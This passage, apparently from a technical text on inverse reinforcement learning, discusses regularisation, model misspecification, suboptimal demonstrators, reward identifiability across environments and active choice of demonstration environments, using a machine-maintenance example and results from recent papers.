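A more direct test is to compare two equal batches of expert labels, one on new expert trajectories and the other on states that the learned policy reached. If the second batch improves rollouts much more than the first, the missing states were the cause. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant of DAgger in a similar way, to test whether long action chunks help mainly by reducing compounding error.

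If neither batch helps and the held-out error stays high, the learner may lack information or a suitable policy class, as in the example of the rattling machine. *Physical AI* (2026) also recommends checking the training choices, the amount of history the policy sees, and differences between the recorded environment and the one where the policy runs. A change in dynamics can also produce low held-out error and poor rollouts, so the first rollouts should be in the environment where the expert worked.

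## Choosing the penalty and testing the assumptions about the expert

Many rewards can fit the same demonstrations. The penalty and the assumed model of the expert determine which one the analyst recovers, and the analyst can use the demonstrations to test only part of either choice.

### What a penalty decides

If the engineer replaced none of the 40 good machines in the logs, the maximum likelihood estimate of the weight is infinite. With a penalty of half the squared log-odds, the fitted probability of replacing a good machine is 6.6%. Such penalties limit variance but also pull the weights towards zero, an effect that fades as the logs grow.

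The penalty continues to affect the estimate in directions that leave behaviour unchanged, however much data there is. For example, the engineer with λ = 1 replaces 10% of good machines and 80% of worn ones. If the reward has three features (good, worn and replaced), the data fix the weight on "replaced" at −3.09 and the weight on "good" minus the weight on "worn" at 2.90. A weak L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, splits this difference into 1.45 for "good" and −1.45 for "worn". An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, is the same for (2.90, 0), (0, −2.90) and every split in between, so the result depends on the solver.

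None of these splits is evidence about the engineer. Suppose the analyst wants to know the lowest price the engineer would accept for the machine, if the engineer earns nothing after the sale. The split (2.90, 0) gives an answer 14.5 higher than (1.45, −1.45), because the two rewards differ by 1.45 at every step. Refitting with another penalty exposes such ties, since any result that changes while the likelihood stays the same came from the penalty.

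The choice of penalty also affects which reward functions are favoured. L2 keeps all the weights small, which suits a task with many minor influences. If only a few features matter, L1 is a better fit because it sets weak weights to exactly zero. But if vibration and temperature always rise together, L1 may drop either one, so a zero weight doesn't show that the engineer ignores that feature. Both penalties also depend on the features' units, so the features should have comparable scales before fitting.

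### Choosing a class of rewards

Adding features makes the class of reward functions more likely to contain the true reward, but also makes overfitting easier. In *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) choose the class that minimizes the empirical risk plus a complexity term.

Their empirical risk uses the fact that an optimal policy has no slope. If the expert is optimal for r, small changes to the policy's parameters θ cannot raise the return, so its gradient is zero. They estimate the gradient from each trajectory and average its length:

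$$\hat\varepsilon(r)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^i_t|s^i_t)\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r(s^i_k,a^i_k)\Big\|.$$

(They call this the estimation error, a name that statisticians usually reserve for the sampling error that the complexity term covers.)

The complexity term comes from the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the data. For linear rewards, it is at most the sum of the feature sizes times the largest allowed weight, divided by √n. Qu and colleagues turn this into a bound R_j on the complexity of the risk for class j. The procedure fits the best reward in each class, computes ε̂(r) + 2R_j, and keeps the class with the lowest total. With high probability, the expected risk of the selected reward exceeds the smallest value of (expected risk + 4R_j) among all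 candidates by at most a term that shrinks like 1/√n. Trying more classes loosens this bound only slightly, because the bound depends on their number only through the square root of a logarithm.

The complexity penalty shrinks as the number of trajectories, n, grows, so more data favour richer classes. Suppose a simple class has an empirical risk of 0.30 and a penalty of 2/√n, while a richer class has a risk of 0.20 and a penalty of 6/√n. The procedure picks the simple class up to 1,600 trajectories and the richer one after that.

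Qu and colleagues tested the method on a linear control problem with a quadratic reward, using 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps. The method chose among five nested classes of polynomials, of which the third was the smallest to contain the true reward. Averaged over 50 trials, the empirical risk fell up to the third class and then changed little, while the penalty kept rising, so their sum was lowest at the third class. In a few trials, the method selected the first or second class.

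The method has two weaknesses as a general test. First, it cannot distinguish a reward from its negative, because both give gradients of the same length, and the zero reward gets a perfect score. Qu and colleagues require non-negative weights that add up to 1, which excludes the zero reward but assumes that the analyst knows the direction of each feature's effect. Second, the average length stays positive even when the gradients cancel. If half the trajectories give a gradient of +1 and half give −1, the average gradient is zero but the average length is 1. The criterion therefore favours rewards with less noisy gradients, even over the true reward.

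### What held-out likelihood cannot detect

For a soft-optimal expert, a simpler approach is to fit each class on some trajectories and compare the log-likelihoods on others. This requires no complexity bound and measures prediction directly, but small errors are hard to detect. If the engineer replaces 10% of good machines and the model predicts 12%, the expected log-likelihood falls by only 0.002 nats per decision. That difference reaches two standard errors only after about 3,800 held-out decisions.

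Held-out data from the same environment can't distinguish equivalent rewards, no matter how much of it there is. Rewards A and B in the earlier example score the same on any logs from the old machine, but they imply different behavior on a machine that wears out faster.

A perfect score wouldn't show that the engineer is soft-optimal, either, because the reward λ log π fits any policy that gives every action positive probability. The two-feature reward also fits the machine perfectly, since it has two weights to match two replacement rates. Testing soft-optimality requires more observed rates than free parameters. For example, the analyst could fit the weights to the old logs and then check whether a replacement fee of 1 lowers the rates to 4% and 74%, as the model predicts.

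### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can be wrong. Statistical misspecification means the function class is too small. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* warns, a wrong parametric reward can then bias the estimates and invalidate their confidence intervals, and a richer class can help. Behavioural misspecification means the expert doesn't choose actions in the assumed way. The fitted reward is still well defined, but it may not be the expert's, and a richer class won't correct this.

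In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in the assumed model of the expert's behaviour are harmless with unlimited data. They count an error as harmless if the fitted reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, under a stricter criterion, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed expert | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
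|---|---|---|
| exactly optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any expert who tries every action and takes the best ones most often | wrong temperature only |
| soft-optimal | no simple description | wrong temperature only |

A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q assumes optimal behaviour afterwards. An engineer who is more careless with good machines than with worn ones still takes the best action most often in each state. The analyst would get the right optimal policy from the Boltzmann model, but perhaps the wrong ranking of the other policies.

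A soft-optimal expert may take a worse action more often than the best one. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task, while another gives no reward and leads to a choice between two options that also give none. With λ = 1, the entropy bonus for that choice is 0.69, so the expert takes the second action 55% of the time, even though it is worse. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the second action is better.

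In the worst case, a wrong discount factor does more damage than a wrong temperature. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can reach a goal directly or through an intermediate stop. Adding 0.9x to the reward for going to the stop and subtracting x from the reward for leaving it does not change the detour's value at γ = 0.9, but raises it by 0.01x at γ = 0.89. If x is 500, the detour gains 5, which may reverse the agent's preference.

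They measure the error by removing shaping and next-state effects from both rewards, scaling each to length 1, and halving the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. For any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, they prove that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. (They describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart.)

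The theorem allows huge rewards that almost cancel, but a restricted reward class can exclude them. With the two-feature reward, assuming γ = 0.95 instead of 0.9 changes the weight on a good machine from 2.90 to 2.64 and leaves the replacement cost at 3.09. Assuming a wear rate of 0.21 instead of 0.20 gives a weight of 2.96 and a replacement cost of 3.15. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward class may avoid their negative results if the true reward belongs to that class. An analyst can check a particular model by refitting it over the plausible range of discount factors and wear rates.

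They also show that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. In a single decision between two actions, an expert who chooses the first 51% of the time and one who chooses it 49% of the time act almost alike but prefer opposite actions. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't prevent this, because shaping can make rewards larger without affecting behaviour. If the confidence interval for the log-odds includes zero, the analyst shouldn't infer which action the expert prefers.

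Some experts are wrong about the task. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such an expert as soft-optimal for a reward close to the true one. More data then bring the estimate closer to the expert's mistaken reward, so the result is at best about as good as the expert.

The analyst needs outside knowledge of how the expert decides to learn both the decision rule and the reward from the same logs. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to infer both. For example, an engineer who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative, and both explanations are about equally simple.

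### A temperature error when costs have known units

Since demonstrations determine only the ratio of the reward to λ, doubling the assumed λ doubles the fitted reward and leaves the likelihood unchanged. If the engineer's λ is 1 but the analyst assumes 2, the fitted weights are 5.80 and −6.19 instead of 2.90 and −3.09. Both rewards rank all policies in the same order, so the error is harmless if the analyst uses the reward by itself.

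The doubled reward becomes harmful when the analyst adds a cost of known size. Suppose rewards are in thousands of dollars and a new disposal fee adds $10,000 to each replacement. Under the true reward, replacing a worn machine now costs 13.09, while a new machine earns 9.31 over its life. The best plan is therefore never to replace, which earns 10.35 starting from a good machine. Under the doubled reward, a replacement costs 16.19 but a new machine appears to earn 18.63, so the planner keeps replacing worn machines, a plan that earns only 4.59 under the true reward.

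An invoice for past replacements would reveal the error if it covers everything the engineer counts as a cost. The engineer's response to a small fee would also reveal it. With a fee of $1,000, the correct model predicts that the engineer replaces 74% of worn machines, and the model with λ = 2 predicts 77%. Separating these predictions by two standard errors takes about 800 decisions on worn machines.

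The doubling is exact only if the fit has no penalty or limit on the weights. An L2 penalty of κ‖w‖²/2 equals κλ²‖w/λ‖²/2, so doubling λ quadruples the penalty's effect on the predicted behaviour. It doubles the effect of an L1 penalty. The analyst should therefore choose the penalty again after changing λ.

### Demonstrators of unequal quality

A factory may have logs from several engineers, none of them optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the analyst to declare how suboptimal each one might be. If d_k is demonstrator k's occupancy measure as a share of steps, a reward r passes if

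$$\max_\pi\ r\cdot d^\pi-r\cdot d_k\;\le\;\varepsilon_k .$$

This amounts to one linear inequality in r for each policy π. Adding a value function as an unknown turns these inequalities into a manageable linear program. The analyst keeps the rewards that satisfy the inequalities for every demonstrator, so a new demonstrator can shrink this set but not enlarge it. The analyst fixes the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

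Suppose there are three equally common kinds of machine and three engineers, each of whom makes the wrong decision for a different kind. The true reward is 1/3 for the right decision on each kind and 0 for the wrong one, so each engineer's average reward is 1/9 below the best possible. With ε_k = 1/9, the true reward passes. If we reverse the reward for one kind of machine, two of the engineers fall 2/9 short, so together the engineers' decisions rule out the reversed reward even though no engineer is optimal.

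Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how far a truly optimal policy can fall short under any reward that passes. Both assume that the declared levels don't exclude the rewards the analyst wants to recover. The first bound is

$$\min_{(d,\varepsilon)}\big(\|d-d^*\|_1+\varepsilon\big),$$

where d* is the optimal policy's occupancy measure and (d, ε) is any weighted average of the demonstrators' pairs (d_k, ε_k). The average demonstrator is at most ε-suboptimal, and moving from d to d* changes the return by at most ‖d − d*‖₁. If only one policy is optimal, this bound is small only when some demonstrator is close to it.

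The second bound doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator. Take any false reward r̃ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. Suppose there is a reward r′ that makes d* optimal and a demonstrator k whose loss under r′ is within δ of the declared limit ε_k. If moving from r′ to r̃ also increases the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k, then that demonstrator's loss under r̃ exceeds

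$$\delta+(\varepsilon_k-\delta)=\varepsilon_k,$$

and r̃ fails. If such a pair exists for every false reward, the optimal policy falls short by at most δ under any reward that passes. This requires demonstrators with varied skills and declared levels that are nearly exact.

Likelihood fitting can fail on such data because it follows the majority. If one engineer makes the right choice 99% of the time and ten others never do, a fit that gives them all the same temperature ranks the wrong choice higher. If the declared levels are 0.01 for the good engineer and 1 for the others, the wrong choice can appear better by at most about 0.01.

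In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts that demonstrators might or might not know. The table shows how far the optimal policy fell short under the recovered reward as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20.

| What each demonstrator knows | Declared levels | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| one more shortcut than the last | 0.428 to 0.002 | 0.594 to 0.330 |
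| one shortcut, different for each | 0.389 to 0.043 | 0.564 to 0.550 |

Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so a constant reward scores a perfect zero on this measure and always passes. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward under which the average demonstrator outperforms a poor baseline policy by the most. In the example with three engineers and a baseline that decides at random, this rule selects the true reward.

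They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using data from five demonstrators, each able to use only one of five tools correctly. The learned scores ranked the optimal answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. A constant reward would score 50% on this test, so the test does measure whether the reward is informative.

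The main practical difficulty is choosing ε_k. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high levels and lowering them while monitoring validation performance. Levels that are too low can exclude the true reward without producing any contradiction, because the constant reward always remains.

### Tracing a bad result to its cause

Most of these models also assume that the expert's policy doesn't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning, for whom this assumption fails. The table lists this and other common problems, with a test for each.

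| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions change with the penalty, but the likelihood doesn't | the penalty is breaking a tie | refit with several penalties and report the range |
| A weight grows until it reaches its limit | some action is missing from the logs | count each action in each state |
| Good fit in training, poor fit on new trajectories | the reward class is too rich | try a smaller class or a stronger penalty |
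| Behaviour cloning predicts held-out actions much better than the reward does | missing features or a wrong expert model | add features, then try another expert model |
| Costly mistakes are as common as cheap ones | the expert isn't soft-optimal | compare mistake rates with losses under independently known costs |
| The expert responds more strongly to a fee than predicted | the assumed λ is too high | estimate λ from the response, or check invoices |
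| The reward changes greatly with a small change in γ or the wear rate | the reward class allows large rewards that nearly cancel | restrict the class using known costs |
| Early and late logs give different rewards | the expert is still learning, or conditions changed | fit the periods separately and check for changes in the task |
| Several demonstrators together give an almost constant reward | some declared levels are too low | raise one level at a time and refit |

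## Collecting demonstrations so that the reward transfers

Rewards A and B from the earlier example fit the engineer's logs equally well at a wear rate of 0.2, however long the logs are, but they predict different behaviour at 0.6. An analyst can therefore learn which is right by watching the engineer maintain a machine with a wear rate of 0.6.

### What a second environment adds

Let d₁ be the amount by which a good machine is worth more than a worn one at wear rate q₁ = 0.2, and d₂ the same amount at q₂ = 0.6. The log-odds of replacing a good machine are a difference in immediate rewards plus 0.9qd. For a worn machine they are another such difference plus 0.9d. The immediate rewards are the same for both machines, so they cancel when we subtract the old log-odds from the new:

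$$\Delta_{\text{good}}=0.9\,(q_2d_2-q_1d_1),\qquad \Delta_{\text{worn}}=0.9\,(d_2-d_1).$$

These are two equations in two unknowns. If B is right, the replacement rates move from 10% and 80% to about 25% and 56%. The log-odds then change by 1.11 and −1.15, so d₁ = 5.0 and d₂ = 3.7. These values determine the shaping function, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version for soft-optimal experts who share a reward but face different dynamics or discount factors. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn their condition into one that an analyst can check. Let P¹ₐ and P²ₐ be the transition matrices for action a in the two environments. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if

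$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each state in each environment, because each environment has its own unknown value function. Its rank is at most 2|S| − 1, because adding a constant to the reward amounts to shaping in both environments. If the rank is lower than that, some other change to the reward also amounts to shaping in both, and so changes neither expert's behaviour. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same obstacle from the theory of shaping. For the machine, the required rank is 3, and any two different wear rates achieve it.

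Some changes don't help distinguish between compatible rewards. For example, the predicted response to a known fee on replacements is the same under all of them. Demonstrations from two engineers with different known discount factors would be enough, even if their machines were identical.

A known end date can also help. Cao and colleagues show that when the reward is the same at every step and the task ends at a fixed time, one environment can be enough if the actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. On the last step before the factory closes, the engineer has no future steps to consider. Reward B then predicts that the engineer replaces only 4% of machines, good or worn, while reward A still predicts 10% of good machines and 80% of worn ones. This works only if the engineer knows the closing date and plans for it.

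### When no number of environments is enough

Suppose the state includes the weather, which no action affects. The engineer may like sunny days, but this preference never changes a decision. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward.

The loss is often harmless, because a planner in a new environment can't change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for the weaker goal of planning in a given new environment. It holds exactly when every reward that fits the observed experts also gives the optimal policy there. In their test on a grid with wind, experts from four environments were enough to plan under new wind distributions, although they didn't identify the reward.

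Restricting the reward to known features can restore identification. In a 400-state model of a firm's investment, the first matrix had rank 552 instead of the 799 needed for identification. But when the reward was built from sales, capital and investment, the firm's three weights were identified exactly.

### Different enough for finite data

The rank condition either holds or fails, but with finite data it also matters how much the wear rates differ. Suppose each log contains 1,000 decisions on good machines and 1,000 on worn ones. With wear rates of 0.2 and 0.6, the estimate of d₁ has a standard error of about 0.4. With wear rates of 0.20 and 0.22, the rank is still 3, but the standard error is about 8, too large to be useful when the true value is 5. Matching the first design's precision would take about 440 times as many decisions.

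*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more extreme example. An agent earns a reward of 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. Actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. The rank condition holds, but the reward with its sign reversed still fits both experts almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the rewarding state, an exact planner using the reversed reward leaves that state at every opportunity and collects about half of the available true reward.

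Each environment has a space of reward changes that amount to shaping there. The principal angles between two such spaces measure how much the environments differ. These angles extend the angle between two lines to larger spaces. Constant reward changes belong to every such space, so the first principal angle is always zero. The second is the smallest angle between the remaining directions, and it is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. For the machine, the second angle is 14 degrees between wear rates of 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.8 degrees between 0.20 and 0.22.

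If both experts lose at most ε̂ under the recovered reward, its optimal policy loses at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

in any environment with the same states and actions, where θ₂ is the second angle and c depends on the problem. The demonstrations from each environment confine the recovered reward to a band around the true reward's shaped versions. Two bands that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small region, while nearly parallel bands overlap in a long one. Replacing the 14-degree pair with the 0.8-degree pair makes the bound about 290 times larger.

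The theorem is more useful for comparing designs than for computing a sample size, because 1/c contains a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, when γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards are at most 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also tested the method in a grid with two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. The recovered rewards transferred better as stronger winds widened the angle.

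Principal angles are also useful when demonstrations come from only one environment. The bound on the loss in a new environment then grows with the square of the sine of the *largest* principal angle between the two environments. A reward learned at a wear rate of 0.20 is therefore fairly safe to use at 0.22, because the angles between these environments are small. The small angles also make the pair useless for identifying the reward.

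### Choosing the next environment

A laboratory may have dozens of environments for a robot but only a few hours of an expert's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner choose one environment from a fixed set in each of n rounds, and the expert then provides m demonstrations there. They assume that the reward is linear in known features, the dynamics are known (otherwise the learner would have to explore first), and the expert is soft-optimal. The learner fits the reward weights by minimising the sum of the min-max losses from all rounds.

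The curvature of that loss shows which directions of the reward can be identified from each environment. It is zero in directions that leave behaviour unchanged, as in the single-environment analysis by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. Villin and colleagues call the space orthogonal to these directions the identifiable subspace. In the discounted machine example, the reward table has four entries. A single wear rate identifies two directions, and adding a second identifies a third, so only a constant added to all four entries remains unidentified.

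Sampling noise from an environment can push the estimate along directions that the environment doesn't identify. Villin and colleagues prevent this by projecting each round's loss onto the identifiable subspace of its environment.

Adaptive choice makes the data dependent, since earlier demonstrations determine where later ones come from. However, once the learner has chosen an environment, the average features of the new demonstrations are still unbiased for that environment. The errors therefore form a martingale difference sequence, like the scores in a long log. Let 𝓘ₖ be the sum of the curvature matrices of the first k chosen environments at the true weights w*. After a warm-up, with probability at least 1 − δ, every later estimate ŵₖ satisfies

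$$(\hat w_k-w^*)^{\top}\mathcal I_k\,(\hat w_k-w^*)\;\le\;\frac{40\,d_*}{m}\log\frac{3\,d_*\,k\,m}{\lambda\delta}.$$

The effective dimension d_* is the number of identifiable directions times the largest ratio of noise to curvature across the available environments. The inequality describes an ellipsoid that is narrower in directions where the data contain more information.

The information gain of environment P is the largest ratio, over all directions v, of the information P would add to the information already collected:

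$$g_k(P)=\max_v\frac{v^{\top}\mathcal I_P\,v}{v^{\top}\mathcal I_k\,v}.$$

The loss from using ŵₖ in environment P is at most gₖ(P) times the right-hand side of the ellipsoid bound. The environment with the largest gain therefore has the weakest guarantee and is the most useful to visit, and the active rule selects it.

Suppose the reward has two unknown weights, and the learner has collected 20 units of information about the first and 0.2 about the second. A demonstration in environment X adds 1 unit about the first weight and 0.01 about the second, while one in Y adds 0.1 and 0.5. The gain is 0.05 for X and 2.5 for Y, so the rule picks Y. It picks Y for 22 demonstrations, after which Y's gain falls below X's. Round-robin selection, which visits the environments in turn, would have collected half of these demonstrations in X.

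### The warm-up and the bound

The curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know. A poor estimate of them could make the calculated gain misleading, so the algorithm begins with a round-robin warm-up. The theory requires the warm-up to last until there is enough information about every identifiable direction to keep the estimate in a region where the curvature is nearly constant.

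Meeting this condition takes more than 900,000 demonstrations, collected one per round, for a ten-step task with λ = 1, features of length at most 1, five identifiable directions and δ = 0.05.

After the warm-up, the gains must shrink. Each visit to an environment with a large gain greatly reduces the volume of the ellipsoid, and the total information grows too slowly for this to happen often. If the warm-up takes at most half the rounds, the loss in a new environment P is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

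$$\frac{d_*\,d_U}{nm}\;+\;g_\perp(P)\,B^2,$$

where d_U is the number of directions that the available environments identify together, and B is the largest allowed length of the weight vector. The quantity g_⊥(P) measures how strongly behaviour in P depends on directions that none of them identifies.

The first term is inversely proportional to the total number of trajectories, nm. It doesn't depend on the number of available environments, which appears in place of d_U in the corresponding bound for round-robin. With 100 environments and ten identifiable directions, the active bound is ten times smaller than the round-robin bound.

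The second term is a bias that more demonstrations from the available environments cannot remove. If none of the factory's machines can break, its logs contain no evidence of how bad a breakage is for the engineer, so a reward learned from them may fail on machines that do break. The bias is zero for every environment in the original set, and for any other environment whose identifiable directions that set already covers. Outside the covered directions, the constants can grow exponentially with the square of the horizon, so the theorem shows where the bias can arise but gives no usable estimate of its size.

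For a task of H steps, the number of demonstrations per round, m, affects the bound only through the total number of demonstrations, as long as m is at most d_*H²/λ. This limit is at least 500 in the ten-step example, so an analyst can collect large batches in each round if the environment is hard to reconfigure.

### Random environments and mazes

Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, which the table shows multiplied by 100. In the uniformly diverse sets, all pairs of environments differ by similar amounts, while in the arbitrarily diverse sets, some environments are nearly redundant and others are isolated.

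| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Round-robin | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One fixed environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Environment design, an earlier method by Buening and co-authors, picks the environment where the current reward estimate is predicted to do worst. In the uniformly diverse sets, most of the improvement came from using several environments instead of one, and the order of visits hardly mattered. Active choice clearly helped in the arbitrarily diverse sets, where it favoured the environments whose rewards transferred well to the rest, along with the most isolated one.

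In both kinds of set, a reward learned from demonstrations in a single environment transferred worse than a policy copied from them. An analyst who can't vary the environment may do better to copy the policy than to learn a reward.

The variant that skips the warm-up performed best, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. The other variant used a third of its demonstrations for the warm-up, far fewer than the theory requires, so the guarantee probably didn't apply to it either. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule works without a warm-up because it starts by choosing environments that cover new directions.

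The second test used 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals of unknown value. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that round-robin reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. Round-robin's 100 demonstrations covered each maze just once, so it could not return to the useful ones.

The active rule often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert wanders at random there if all the reachable cells have the same reward, but would linger in a cell with a higher reward. Random wandering is therefore evidence that the ordinary cells have equal rewards, which is hard to infer when the expert is heading for a goal.

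When the expert has to follow a schedule fixed in advance, the analyst can compute the gains with all weights set to zero. This assumes that the expert acts uniformly at random, so the analyst can plan the schedule without any demonstrations.

### One source and one target

Often the analyst has recorded data from one environment and needs a policy for another. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The source data come from a soft-optimal expert, and the target data can come from anyone.

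They select a single reward by fixing its average in each state under an anchor policy, a generalisation of the anchor action. The method doesn't test this choice. As in the machine example, different anchors can give very different predictions for the target, and better estimation can't determine which prediction is right.

Given the anchor, a function q₁ that represents the reward solves a Bellman equation in the source, and the Q-function q₂ solves another in the target. Let b₁(q₁) and b₂(q₁,q₂) be the amounts by which candidates miss these equations. The second contains q₁ because the target's reward comes from the source. The modular method solves the first equation, then inserts the result into the second. The coupled method solves both at once:

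$$\min_{q_1,q_2}\max_{\ell_1,\ell_2}\;\tfrac12\|q_2\|^2+\langle\ell_1,\hat b_1(q_1)\rangle+\langle\ell_2,\hat b_2(q_1,q_2)\rangle.$$

The functions ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are used to find states and actions where the estimated equations fail. The errors b̂ are not squared, which avoids the variance bias that Kang and colleagues had to subtract.

Coupling removes the leading effect of an incomplete fit in the source, but not the effect of errors in the source dynamics. Suppose the source equation is q = 1 + 0.9q, with the solution 10, and the fit stops early at 9.8. The two sides of the equation then differ by 0.02. Dividing this difference by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.2, the amount missing from the fit, and the coupled system makes this correction implicitly. If the analyst has estimated the coefficient as 0.89 instead of 0.9, the same correction gives 9.09, which solves the wrong equation.

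The guarantee requires three kinds of coverage. Both the target data and the source data must cover the states and actions that the best target policy visits, and the source data must also cover those that the anchor policy visits in the source. For example, if machines wear faster in the target and the best policy there leaves worn machines running, the source logs must include enough cases where the engineer kept a worn machine running.

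For finite function classes that contain the true solutions, Hao and colleagues bound the squared error in q₂ by a term of order 1/√n₁ plus one of order 1/√n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of source and target transitions. The policy's loss is at most proportional to the square root of this bound, so halving the guaranteed loss takes 16 times as much data. The modular method has the same rate with different constants, and they don't claim that coupling does better in every sample.

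In a sepsis simulator with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, coupling reduced the squared error in the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The loss of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Coupling is therefore more useful when the analyst needs accurate values than when only the policy matters.

### More trajectories or another environment

To decide whether to record more trajectories, the analyst can compare what all the rewards that fit the current data predict for the target. If the predictions converge as the logs grow, more trajectories will help. If they keep differing, the analyst needs a different environment or outside knowledge, such as a resale price. When the dynamics are known, the analyst can check this before recording anything by computing either the second rank condition of Rolland and colleagues or the part of the target's curvature that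 the available environments do not cover.

The first demonstrations in a new environment are usually the most valuable, but this advantage fades as more are collected. After 1,000 decisions per state at each of the two wear rates, the old machine's log contributes about two thirds of the variance of d₁, because the engineer rarely replaces good machines there. The best split of a larger budget would put about 58% of the decisions on the old machine.

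The choice of a new environment should depend on the target environment. A machine that wears out faster is a good choice if wear will change, but demonstrations on it give no information about breakages. If the expert can work in the target environment, demonstrations there are the most direct evidence, and behaviour cloning may be enough.
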